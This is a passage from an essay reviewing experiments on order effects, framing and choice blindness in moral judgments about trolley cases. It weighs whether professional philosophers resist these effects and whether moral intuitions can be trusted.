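Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) proposed instead that an earlier case changes which part of a later one people attend to. Push has a single causal chain, in which the push kills the man and his death leads to the rescue. Switch has two branches, because flipping the switch saves the five and, separately, kills the one. People who see Switch first tend to focus on the branch that leads to the rescue. People who see Push first are already thinking about an action that leads to a death, so they notice the same connection in Switch and give it more weight. Seeing Switch first doesn't affect judgments of Push in the same way, because it draws attention to an action that leads directly to a rescue, and in Push the rescue happens only through the man's death.

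This causal account predicts an order effect even when neither case is upsetting, as long as people already judge the two differently and can match the relevant path in one to a path in the other. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested it with a case in which the agent pushes the five people off the track, and the train then kills someone further along who had not been in danger. Mihailov and colleagues report that judging this case and Push together produced no order effect, as the causal account predicts. If lingering aversion to Push caused order effects, it should have made pushing the five to safety seem worse. A simple desire for consistency also fits the result poorly, since both cases involve pushing people and both end with one dead and five alive.

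Another possibility is that the first case changes what people believe. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) studied a principle that most people say they accept: in life-or-death situations, one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Some participants saw the Transplant case, in which one healthy person's organs could save five patients. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to take the organs. Other participants saw unrelated cases. Everyone then rated the principle on an unmarked slider, which made it hard to remember the exact answer later.

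The Transplant group agreed with the principle less (d = 0.79). About six hours later, when a passing emotion should have faded, participants rated the principle again without seeing Transplant again, and the difference was still 0.59. Only 67 of the original 195 people came back for the second part, so the later estimate is rough, although their first ratings did not differ detectably from those of the people who dropped out.

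Belief revision would also explain the asymmetry. Condemning Push conflicts with the principle of saving the most lives, so it gives people a reason to trust the principle less, and they then have less reason to approve of Switch. Approving of Switch agrees with the principle, so it gives them no reason to revise it. However, Horne and colleagues measured agreement with the principle, not verdicts on Switch, so it is an inference that trusting the principle less lowers approval of Switch. If belief revision is the cause, Push should still affect judgments of Switch hours later. Testing this would be a good way to distinguish belief revision from an explanation based on momentary attention.

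All of these explanations are easier to believe if people can already see both sides of Switch. Knobe argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that when a thought experiment produces powerful intuitions on opposite sides, this is mainly because individual people have conflicting intuitions, rather than because different people have different ones. An earlier case would then only need to strengthen one of the reactions a person already has.

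### Replacing people with teacups

Mihailov and colleagues tried to separate emotion from causal structure by making the cases less upsetting. In one experiment they replaced Push with Drop, in which the person falls through a trapdoor instead of being pushed. In others they used teacups. A toy train is about to break five cups, and someone can divert it so that it breaks only one. In the counterpart to Push, a toy truck is about to break the cups, and the only way to stop it is to throw another cup at it. These cases have the same causal structure as the originals, but few people feel strongly about broken cups.

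| What the agent sacrifices | Cases | Question | Effect on Switch of coming second | Effect on the other case of coming second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Switch and Push | Should the agent act? | Less acceptable (d = 0.60) | No clear change |
| A person | Switch and Drop | Should the agent act? | No clear change | No clear change |
| A teacup | Switch and throwing | Did the agent break a household rule? | No clear change | No clear change |
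| A teacup | Switch and throwing | Should the agent act? | Less acceptable (d = 0.45) | More acceptable (d = 0.27) |
| A person | Switch and Push | Did the agent break the rule not to kill? | Slightly more of a violation (d = 0.29) | No clear change |

The experiment with Drop is weaker evidence against the emotion account than Mihailov and colleagues suggest. People distinguished Switch from Drop more sharply when Switch came first, which is a kind of order effect, but judgments of each case, taken separately, did not change enough to rule out chance. The emotion account also predicts a smaller effect from a less upsetting case. Mihailov and colleagues reply that people judge Switch and Drop more alike to begin with, which leaves less room for one case to change judgments of the other, but the data fit both explanations.

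The teacup cases are harder for the emotion account to explain. When people were asked what the agent should do, order changed their answers even though nobody was in danger. But the effect ran in both directions, whereas under the causal account only answers to Switch should change. When people were asked about the household rule, order had no detectable effect. The type of question can't explain this by itself, because order still had a borderline effect when people were asked about a rule against killing and the victims were human. Mihailov and colleagues conclude that causal paths may matter less to people when the things at stake have no moral standing of their own.

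The desire for consistency may explain the two-way effect better. If people have no firm view about either teacup case, their first answer can shift their second toward it. If they have a firm view about Push and a weaker one about Switch, only their judgment of Switch will change. The asymmetry would then depend on how firmly people hold each judgment, which researchers could test by asking people how confident they are before showing them the second case. This explanation doesn't account for the household rule result, though, and more than one mechanism is probably involved. The two-way effect also comes from a single experiment that other researchers still need to repeat.

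### Can an order effect be a case of learning?

In nearly all of these experiments, people rated each case before seeing the next. Someone who rates Switch after Push has therefore already considered Push and may have learned something from it. Horne and Livengood call a change of this kind an updating effect. They reserve the term "genuine ordering effect" for a difference between orders that remains when researchers measure judgments after everyone has seen all the cases. In their view, an updating effect alone gives no reason to call a judgment unreliable, because the earlier case may have been relevant.

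It is fair to criticize the trolley experiments as evidence of error, because Wiegmann and colleagues' software did not let participants change an earlier rating. Some of those who approved of Switch at the start might have wanted to withdraw their approval after considering Push. The gap between 4.08 and 2.68 shows that considering Push influences ratings of Switch, but not that the two groups still disagreed at the end.

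Suppose Ana judges Push and then Switch, while Ben judges Switch and then Push. Once both have finished, they have the same cases to learn from. If their final views still differ, learning alone would not justify the difference.

In the standard mathematical model of learning, the order in which someone considers the cases doesn't change their final judgment. Suppose someone starts with even odds that flipping the switch is wrong. Thinking about Push doubles the odds, and thinking about Switch divides them by three. The odds end at two to three whichever case comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

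A more flexible model, Jeffrey conditionalization, allows for evidence that leaves a person uncertain, and in this model order can matter. Suppose Push leaves a reader 70 percent confident that killing an innocent person is always wrong, while Switch leaves her 40 percent confident. She is certain that flipping the switch is wrong if the principle is true, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that flipping it is wrong if the principle is false. If she reads Switch last, she ends up 52 percent confident that flipping the switch is wrong (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2). If she reads Push last, she ends up 76 percent confident (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2).

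This is a poor defense of the trolley results. Order matters here only because the second case replaces the confidence that the first one produced, so the reader loses what she had learned. The last case also has the most influence here, whereas if the usual order effect lasted to the end, the people who started with Push would judge most harshly.

Horne and Livengood make the better argument that order itself can be evidence. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl learns something different from a child who sees a scowl and then a laugh. Order matters there because a mother's mood changes over time, and the later expression is better evidence of how she feels now. But whether it is wrong to flip the switch doesn't change between reading one case and the next, so the order of two imaginary cases provides no such evidence.

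The asymmetry also gives some reason to doubt that learning explains everything. If people can learn from Push to take the one death in Switch more seriously, it is not obvious why they shouldn't learn from Switch to take the five lives in Push more seriously. A defender could answer that Push is the clearer case, and that people should let clear cases guide them in unclear ones. Without final verdicts on both cases, the closest evidence comes from *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012), which found that philosophers' agreement with general principles depended on the order in which they had judged the cases.

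### Does order change what people count as a reason?

Some philosophers think ethics should not be founded on verdicts about particular acts. Moral intuitionists hold that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. For W. D. Ross, these truths concern what counts for or against an act, such as the fact that it would break a promise or save a life. Philip Stratton-Lake argued in 2014 that such judgments should be immune to order effects. Whatever someone decides about the trolley problem, it is hard to imagine her denying that saving five people counts in favor of acting.

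In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, James Andow tested whether the order of cases changes what people consider morally relevant. Participants read about acts that save five people and kill one, then rated their agreement that the five lives count in favor of the act and that the one death counts against it. Three of the experiments varied the order of the cases, each with different wording. In the first, 82 percent agreed that saving the five counts in favor of flipping the switch when they saw that case first, compared with 69 percent when they saw it after a case in which the agent pushes someone off a bridge by hand. The difference was similar in the second experiment, but it could have been due to chance.

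In the third experiment, Andow used the clearest wording and asked whether saving the five was "at least one moral reason" to act. Agreement was 93 percent when Switch came first and 75 percent when it followed the pushing case. Andow concludes that order effects on these judgments are mostly small, with exceptions. This exception is large, with a difference in average ratings of about d = 0.7, roughly the size of the effect that Mihailov and colleagues found on verdicts. Depending on the experiment and the statement, about 6 to 40 percent of participants also rejected claims that intuitionists regard as self-evident.

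Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many participants had misunderstood the question. Someone who thinks pushing is wrong might deny that the five lives "count in favor" of it because she takes the phrase to mean that pushing is justified. Dabbagh gave 399 people Switch and Push with either Andow's original wording or a clearer version. In the clearer version, participants first said whether the agent should act, so that they could give their overall verdict separately. They then said whether each consequence, "evaluated on its own", counted for or against the act.

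| Does saving the five count in favor? | Original wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, judged first | 91% | 95% |
| Switch, judged after Push | 62% | 93% |
| Push, judged first | 48% | 82% |
| Push, judged after Switch | 69% | 80% |

With the original wording, order had a large effect and changed judgments about both Push and Switch. The effect disappeared with the clearer wording, and agreement across all the statements rose from 66 to 87 percent. That is close to the 90 percent who correctly answered a simple question about which of three people was the shortest, so some of those who still disagreed may not have been paying attention.

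The clearer version made agreement easier in other ways too. Dabbagh told participants that saving the five was "a positive aspect" of the act before asking whether they agreed that it counted in favor. Dabbagh also replaced the six-point scale with a choice between "agree" and "disagree", which would hide any change in how strongly people agreed. Because Dabbagh made all these changes at once, the experiment can't show which one removed the order effect. Andow's third experiment had also been designed to separate reasons from verdicts, but the order effect remained.

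Still, Dabbagh's results make it plausible that people reliably recognize the considerations on each side when asked about each one separately. That helps intuitionists like Ross, but it doesn't settle whether to flip the switch. Ana and Ben can agree that five lives count in favor and one death counts against, and still disagree about which matters more because they read the cases in different orders. Ross himself denied that we can ever know what we ought to do all things considered.

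## Are professional philosophers less affected?

Most participants in these experiments had no training in moral philosophy, so a philosopher can object that the researchers tested the wrong people. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defence. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini gives a comparison from Kirk Ludwig. Untrained people have unreliable intuitions about the sizes of infinite collections, but nobody distrusts professional mathematicians because of it. Training in philosophy might likewise protect ethicists from influences that sway everyone else.

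*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. But Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that this expertise defence depends on two claims researchers can check: that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and that irrelevant factors influence them less.

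Rini adds in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that philosophers could be experts in two ways. They might have better intuitions, or they might have the same intuitions as everyone else but use them better, by discarding the unreliable ones and building theories on the rest. Finding order effects in philosophers' verdicts counts against their having better intuitions, but leaves open whether they later correct for these effects.

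Philosophers are also the best human test of what careful reflection does to moral judgments. Reaching reflective equilibrium requires comparing many cases, principles and arguments. Nobody has finished doing this, but a professor who has taught the trolley problem for years has done far more of it than a student who first reads about Switch in a questionnaire. Philosophers also seem to reason well in general. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on simple math problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers did. If order still changes how such people judge Switch, a little extra thought is unlikely to protect everyone else from order effects.

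### The 2012 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman published the pioneering experiment in 2012. They compared people with graduate degrees in philosophy, academics from other fields, and people outside academia, using three families of cases:

- Trolley-type pairs, such as Push and Switch.
- Moral luck pairs, in which the same conduct has different results. For example, a drunk driver hits a tree in one case and a girl in the other.
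- Action-omission pairs, which contrast doing harm with failing to prevent it. In one case, someone snatches away a drowning person's life vest, and in the other, someone fails to offer a life vest.

Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Order mostly affects Switch, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman counted how many people gave both trolley cases the same rating. Schwitzgebel reported in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011) that 54 percent of philosophers did so when Switch came first and 73 percent when Push came first. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 percent. Across all three families, the order effects were slightly larger for philosophers than for the other two groups, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

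After participants had judged all the cases, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means to saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing the Doctrine of Double Effect. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch before Push, 62 percent endorsed it, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports a larger difference when the order of the moral luck cases is also considered. When both the trolley cases and the moral luck cases came in the order that encourages people to distinguish the cases in each pair, 70 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both pairs came in the reverse order. Among PhDs with a background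 in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

Everybody had seen the same cases by the time they answered, so this gap is what Horne and Livengood call a genuine ordering effect.

Non-philosophers' views on the doctrine did not shift in this way, perhaps because many did not connect the abstract principle with stories they had read much earlier. Philosophers know that Push and Switch are the standard illustrations of the doctrine. Schwitzgebel suspects that the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then picked a principle to justify them. If so, their training helped the order effect spread from their verdicts on the cases to their views on the doctrine.

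One reader of Schwitzgebel's blog objected that philosophers are supposed to look for principles that explain their verdicts, and that this makes a normal method of ethics look like a fallacy. Schwitzgebel answered that someone can rationalize a verdict and still reach a true principle, but that something has gone wrong if the principle depends on a factor the philosopher would not accept as a reason. Fitting principles to verdicts is a sensible method, but it carries any errors in the verdicts into the principles.

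### More expertise and more time to think

For their 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman emailed philosophers and other academics at US departments they had not contacted before. Their final sample included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors specializing in ethics.

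Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. They then chose between programs in two versions of the disease problem, one about an illness and one about a nuclear accident. One of the two versions described the outcomes as people saved, and the other described them as deaths. Finally, they gave their views on moral principles.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect on arguments for and against their initial view, and on how they would respond to variants of the case or other descriptions of it. These participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before they could see the question. Most took much longer. Their median time for the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for participants without these instructions.

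| Response | Who | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch alike | All respondents | Switch first: 24% | Push first: 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch alike | All respondents | Switch first: 46% | Drop first: 70% |
| Chose the risky program | Philosophers | "Saved": 32% | "Die": 79% |
| Chose the risky program | Other academics | "Saved": 43% | "Die": 83% |
| Endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect | Philosophers | Switch first: 59% | Push or Drop first: 62% |
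| Endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect | Other academics | Switch first: 51% | Push or Drop first: 58% |

On the seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean worse, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62). The average for Push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2 (d = 0.18). Smaller experiments could easily have missed a change of that size, so coming second may affect Push a little after all.

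Reflection changed people's answers without making them less dependent on order. Thirty-nine percent of people given the instructions to reflect rated their two trolley cases alike, compared with 54 percent of those not given them. But order made about the same difference in both groups. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* puts the figures for philosophers given the instructions at around 23 percent when Switch came first and 39 percent when the footbridge case came first. Ninety-eight seconds is a short time for philosophy, so this is evidence about pausing to think, not about months of work on a problem.

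The wording of the disease problem shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and other academics' choices by 40, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Choices were closer to an even split in the second problem, which used the opposite wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite this as evidence against Mandel's "at least" explanation. If the effect came from people reading the numbers as "at least" that many, the wording should have had as large an effect in the second problem, and people who knew the research should have realized that the numbers were exact.

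Seventy-seven percent of the philosophers said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine, 40 percent said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20 percent claimed expertise. For framing effects, the figures were 62, 26 and 13 percent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reduction in the effects among people who reported familiarity, stable opinions or expertise. The order effect was particularly large among professors who specialized in ethics. Of these, 26 percent rated the trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56 percent did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the share rose from 42 to 52 percent.

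Those numbers are consistent with some benefit from training. The two groups of philosophers combined shifted by roughly 14 points, which implies a shift of about 27 points among the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and they found no such difference in the ratings of individual cases. If training in ethics were responsible, the specialists should have shifted least, but their 30-point shift was three times that of the other philosophers. With only 99 specialists in the comparison, that gap could also be due to chance.

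### The effect on principles did not replicate

The 2012 result about the Doctrine of Double Effect did not replicate. In 2015, philosophers who saw Switch first were 3 points less likely to endorse the doctrine, whereas in 2012 they had been 16 points more likely to. The confidence interval for the 2015 result runs from 12 points less likely to 6 points more likely, which excludes an effect as large as the original.

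The later experiment left out the moral luck and action-omission cases, added the disease problem and asked half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to those of 2012 without already knowing about research on philosophers' responses. Among them, endorsement was almost the same in both orders (55 and 54 percent), but the group was too small to rule out a 16-point effect. Order may change philosophers' principles only in some settings, but the 62 and 46 percent reported earlier are not an established finding.

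Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some evidence that the choice of cases influenced philosophers' principles. They asked whether it is better or worse to harm one person in a personal, face-to-face way when helping several others. Of the philosophers who had judged Drop, 32 percent said the personal way was better, compared with 22 percent of those who had judged Push. This is weaker evidence of error than an order effect would be, because the two groups had considered different cases and may have learned different things from them.

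### "You" or Jim?

Tobia and colleagues instead tested whether moral judgments depend on who must act in a story, the reader or somebody else. They used a story by Bernard Williams in which a captain is about to execute twenty villagers, but offers to free the rest if a visitor shoots one of them. For some participants the visitor was "you", and for others it was Jim. The participants were 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers with PhDs, whom the researchers surveyed at a conference.

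They also gave 49 philosophers a version of Switch in which the bystander was either "you" or John, and compared the answers with those Nadelhoffer and Feltz collected from undergraduates in 2008.

| Judgment | Students, "you" | Students, named person | Philosophers, "you" | Philosophers, named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor is obligated to shoot one villager | 19% | 53% | 36% | 9% |
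| The bystander may flip the switch | 65% | 90% | 89% | 64% |

Students demanded less of themselves when the scenario was about "you" than they demanded of Jim when it was about him, while philosophers demanded more of themselves.

Perhaps philosophers think they would act from better motives than Jim, which might be a relevant difference. Tobia and colleagues reply that anyone making this defense would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true. That argument may no longer matter much, because the effect itself is doubtful. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that another experiment by Tobia and others reproduced it, but a later, larger study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found no clear effect in either group. Horvath and Wiegmann write on Daily Nous that the effect is probably not real, and they mention another failed replication.

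### Irrelevant options

Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer found a way to change ethicists' verdicts on Push, although the order of the usual trolley cases hardly affects those verdicts. As Kauppinen describes the experiment, a train in their version of Push threatens nine people, and the agent can save them by pushing one person in front of it. Another case, Six Options, adds more ways to stop the train, such as dropping two people through a trapdoor or redirecting a second train, which would kill four people.

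Of the ethicists who judged Push first, 32 percent found it acceptable to push the one person, compared with 55 percent of those who had already judged Six Options. In Six Options itself, 49 percent approved of pushing.

Kauppinen explains the result as a decoy effect. Pushing one person is hard to compare with redirecting a train, but it is plainly better than dropping two people. The easy comparison makes pushing look good, even though nobody needs to choose dropping two. To be consistent, someone who approves of pushing in Six Options may then approve of it in Push.

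Kauppinen thinks that ethicists would normally refuse to rely on intuition in a case as complicated as Six Options, and would instead work out the answer from principles and simpler comparisons. That policy is reasonable for Six Options, but it does not explain away the 23-point difference in Push, one of the simplest and most familiar cases in ethics.

### Five biases in one experiment

Wiegmann and Horvath (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, tested five biases on moral philosophers and laypeople. All participants saw five cases in the same order. One group saw only cases designed to increase agreement with a moral claim, and the other saw only cases designed to decrease it. The table gives the results they report on Daily Nous. A "clear" effect passed a standard two-sided test of significance, while a "weak" one passed only a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because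 it considers only changes in the predicted direction.

| Bias | What differs between the versions | Laypeople | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the question mentions the people saved or the person killed | Clear | None detected |
| Prospect | Whether the disease problem mentions lives saved or deaths | Clear | Clear |
| Accounting | How people mentally group costs and benefits | Weak | Weak |
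| Decoy | Whether there is an extra, inferior option | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | Whether the agent is "you" or someone else | None detected | None detected |

Averaged across the five cases, the biases influenced both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Wiegmann and Horvath looked at each case separately, they found that philosophers were less biased in Focus and Prospect, but the groups did not differ significantly in the other three.

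This is the best evidence so far that philosophers have an advantage, but it is fairly fragile. Making five comparisons gives five chances to find a difference by luck. When Schwitzgebel asked about this in the comments on Daily Nous, Wiegmann replied that the researchers had not corrected for it, and that after a correction the advantage in Prospect would remain significant but the one in Focus would not. Wiegmann still expected the Focus result to replicate. The Prospect result is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiment, in which the same kind of wording changed philosophers' judgments at least as much as those of other academics. Nearly all of those other academics had PhDs, so education in general may help a little, and philosophy may add nothing to it.

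Even if both advantages are real, they don't support the expertise defence in its usual form. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist. A philosopher who wants to rely on a judgment would need experimental evidence about each kind of influence, and the defence was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

### Are philosophers like other experts?

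Jesper Ryberg has argued that ethics differs from fields such as mathematics and chess in ways that make expert intuition unlikely. One of his arguments is that novices have no immediate opinion about a difficult proof or chess position, whereas people with no training have strong opinions about difficult moral cases, which suggests that moral intuitions do not come from training. Rini replies that untrained people also have strong opinions about physics, medicine and law. People readily diagnose their own illnesses, for example, but doctors are still better at it.

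Ryberg's other argument is harder to answer. A mathematician can check an intuition by trying to prove it, and a chess player finds out about a bad move by losing, but a philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a counterintuitive implication does not usually find out later, by some independent method, whether that was correct. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues similarly argue that experts in many fields improve because they get clear and immediate feedback, which philosophers don't get. Kauppinen accepts that this is a real difference. Physics and medicine are poor comparisons, since physicists see experiments fail and doctors see patients get worse. Law may be closer, because judges often learn of a mistake only when other judges disagree with them.

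These comparisons mattered most before anyone had tested philosophers. Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that physicists don't stop work to investigate their own abilities just because undergraduates are bad at experiments, and that philosophers shouldn't either. This is a fair reply to evidence about undergraduates, but it does little to answer experiments on philosophers themselves, so the defence now depends on whether those experiments were good tests.

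### Familiar cases and doubtful samples

Rini finds it strange that order affects philosophers. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years should be able to remember her view and report it, and the order of cases in a questionnaire can't change what she concluded years ago. If the order changes her answer anyway, she might not be an expert, she might have answered without paying attention, or she might never have settled on a view. Her view might also change from one occasion to another, which threatens the expertise defence only if she doesn't know that it changes.

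There is good evidence that many philosophers have no firm view. In an online survey that allowed a range of answers, only 47.9 percent of philosophers simply accepted or rejected switching in the trolley case. The rest chose answers such as "leaning toward" one side. Rini also cites a study by Jennifer Wright, in which order influenced laypeople less when they were confident in their judgments. Philosophers might therefore know which of their intuitions to distrust.

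Rini was criticizing the experiments by Tobia and colleagues and the 2012 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. The 2015 experiment addresses much of this criticism. The effects were no smaller among participants who reported familiarity with the cases or stable views, or among the half who were made to slow down. The remaining weakness is that participants had to judge the stability of their own views. Rini suggests that a better test would question the same philosophers on two occasions, record their confidence and let them answer that they have no settled view.

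Rini also estimates that the manipulations affected between a quarter and a half of the philosophers, and finds this reassuring. However, those are minimum figures, because they come from differences between groups, and they cover only one influence at a time. A philosopher unaffected by order could still be affected by extra options.

Participants chose whether to respond, reported their own qualifications and, in the 2015 experiment, were nearly all American. The most accomplished ethicists may be the least likely to fill in an online questionnaire. This self-selection makes the comparison between philosophers and other people less secure, since different kinds of people may have volunteered from each group. It does not undermine the order effects, because the researchers randomized the order among those who responded.

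### Does published philosophy correct the errors?

Kauppinen's main objection is that answering a questionnaire is nothing like doing philosophy. When Thomson introduces a case, the reader knows which principle it is meant to test and which other cases bear on it. A survey participant gets a story without that context and has no reputation at stake. Kauppinen also criticizes Schwitzgebel and Cushman for asking how bad each act is, when philosophers mostly want to know whether it is permissible. Someone can think two acts are both impermissible but one is worse than the other.

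In their published work, philosophers often treat weak intuitions with caution. Kauppinen's example is Jeff McMahan, who argues that a pedestrian may kill a careful driver in self-defense if the driver is about to kill her in a freak accident. McMahan's theory supports that verdict, but he doesn't treat the verdict as strong evidence for the theory, because most people's intuitions about the case are weak. Other philosophers then look for mistakes in that work. A philosopher who condemns flipping the switch only because she read Push first will soon meet colleagues who disagree and ask for her reasons.

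This is a defence of how philosophers use intuitions, and the experiments provide less evidence against it. The strongest evidence that order effects spread to philosophers' theories was the 2012 result about the Doctrine of Double Effect, and Kauppinen reasonably takes encouragement from its failure to replicate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at whether the order of cases in published papers on the trolley problem is related to the papers' conclusions. Schwitzgebel reports that they noticed no strong relationship.

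But Kauppinen has little direct evidence that criticism removes the effects, and doubts that anyone can test expertise in judging cases without using their own judgment to assess other people's. That would be a problem if the assessors shared the same bias. Kauppinen thinks it highly unlikely that most people accept flipping the switch merely because they encountered Switch first. The experiments support this, since most people who judge Switch on its own also accept flipping the switch.

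Loop is a more worrying case. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that ethicists may find it permissible to turn the trolley in Loop because Thomson introduced the case alongside Switch. In a lecture course, Otsuka gave students a footbridge case and then a looping variant of it before they had heard of Switch. Most of those who offered an opinion said that turning the trolley in the looping case was wrong. A show of hands in one class is weak evidence, but it suggests that criticism may not correct every order effect. Philosophers can expose each other's order effects if they read the cases in different orders, but they may see only agreement if the whole profession learned them in the same order.

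## Do people notice when their moral answers are reversed?

A person who worries that wording or question order influenced her verdict can look at it again and ask whether she still agrees. If she does, that seems to be good evidence that the verdict is really hers, and an extrapolating system might use the same check before treating a prediction as someone's values. Choice blindness experiments test how reliable this check is by showing people an answer they did not give as if it were their own.

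### Swapped photographs

In the original card-trick experiment, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose one from each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

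Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps when they happened. Afterward the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped pictures. Even counting the swaps reported afterward, participants caught no more than 26 percent. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Before explaining the trick, the researchers also asked the people who had noticed nothing whether they would notice such a swap, and 84 percent said they would.

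Some participants must have invented their reasons, because they praised features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others praised features that only their original choice had, such as a smile, when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may also make up many of their reasons for real choices. The similar ratings don't establish this, because people may just be good at finding something to like in whichever face they are looking at.

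Few people have much at stake in which of two strangers is more attractive, so it would be more surprising if they failed to notice a change to their moral opinions than a change to that choice.

### A survey that reverses its own statements

Hall and colleagues tested this with 160 people whom they met walking through a park. Each participant rated 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree") on a two-page questionnaire attached to a clipboard. The trick worked as follows:

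1. A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page carried some of the statements. Underneath it, the page itself carried the same statements with their meaning reversed.
2. The participant rated the statements on the first page, folded the page over the back of the clipboard and went on to the second page.
3. A patch of stronger glue on the back of the clipboard pulled the slip off the first page.
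4. When the participant turned back to the first page, she found her own ratings, unchanged, beside the reversed statements.

A participant might have given an 8 to the statement that the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. She would now see that 8 beside a statement that the government should be permitted to do so. The experimenter asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain their ratings. To make sure participants understood what a rating meant, the experimenter first restated it as a question, such as "So you do agree that…?"

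One group of 81 people rated general principles, such as one about whether an act that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news, including surveillance, Israel's conflict with Hamas, and sheltering immigrants the government had ordered to leave. The researchers counted a reversal as corrected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it or said afterward that something had felt wrong. They excluded 13 cases in which the trick failed and 36 in which the participant had chosen the midpoint, since reversing a neutral answer doesn't change it.

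| What participants rated | Corrected at once | Reported afterward | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Both groups | 41.3% | 4.4% | 47.2% |

People accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one of their two. Almost nobody suspected a trick. Those who noticed a problem assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The bottom row of the table doesn't add up, since 41.3 and 4.4 make 45.7, not 47.2. The total of 47.2 fits the two rows above it, so the mistake is probably in the 4.4, which should be close to 6. The article's text also gives 8 percent as the share of reversed principles that participants reported afterward, while its table gives 10.6 percent. These discrepancies are too small to matter much.

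Some of the reversed statements were not strict opposites of the originals. One said that it was morally deplorable to shelter the immigrants, and its reversal said that it was morally commendable. Someone who thinks sheltering them is acceptable but not admirable can disagree with both, so she could accept the reversal without contradicting herself. But a participant who had agreed that it was deplorable would contradict herself by accepting the reversal. The surveillance statement doesn't have this problem, because there is no middle position between "forbidden" and "permitted". Hall and colleagues found no differences in acceptance between individual statements, which suggests that the imperfect opposites explain little of the result.

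### Arguing for the opposite view

Inattention could explain why a participant lets a reversed answer stand, but it is a less likely explanation when the participant argues for that answer. Hall and colleagues transcribed the recorded explanations and removed the experimenter's words and any explicit mention of the rating's direction. Three raters who didn't know which answers the researchers had reversed then read the transcripts and judged, on the same nine-point scale, how strongly each participant agreed with the statement.

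The raters' scores correlated at 0.59 with participants' ratings for unaltered answers and at 0.71 with the reversed positions for accepted reversals, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Participants who had been strongly against something tended to argue strongly for it, and those with milder views argued mildly, so they did more than drift toward the middle. Hall and colleagues counted an argument as unequivocally reversed only if all three raters placed it on the opposite side from the participant's original answer. By this standard, 53 percent of the participants argued against their own view at least once.

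A political experiment illustrates how people can defend answers that have been altered. During the 2016 campaign, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020, *Depolarizing American voters*) asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. One man rated Clinton far more experienced, marking the scale 94 percent of the way toward her side. The researchers secretly moved his mark to 59 percent. When they asked him to explain the altered rating, he said both candidates were experienced in their own fields, Trump as a successful businessman and Clinton through her years in office.

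He may well have believed both of those things when he first marked his answer. Dabbagh's experiment on moral relevance suggested that most people can recognize the considerations on each side of a case when asked about them separately. A participant who has to defend an unfamiliar rating can then choose the considerations that support it. She can do this without saying anything she disbelieves, and she confabulates only in claiming that these considerations led to her answer.

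### The same method with political opinions

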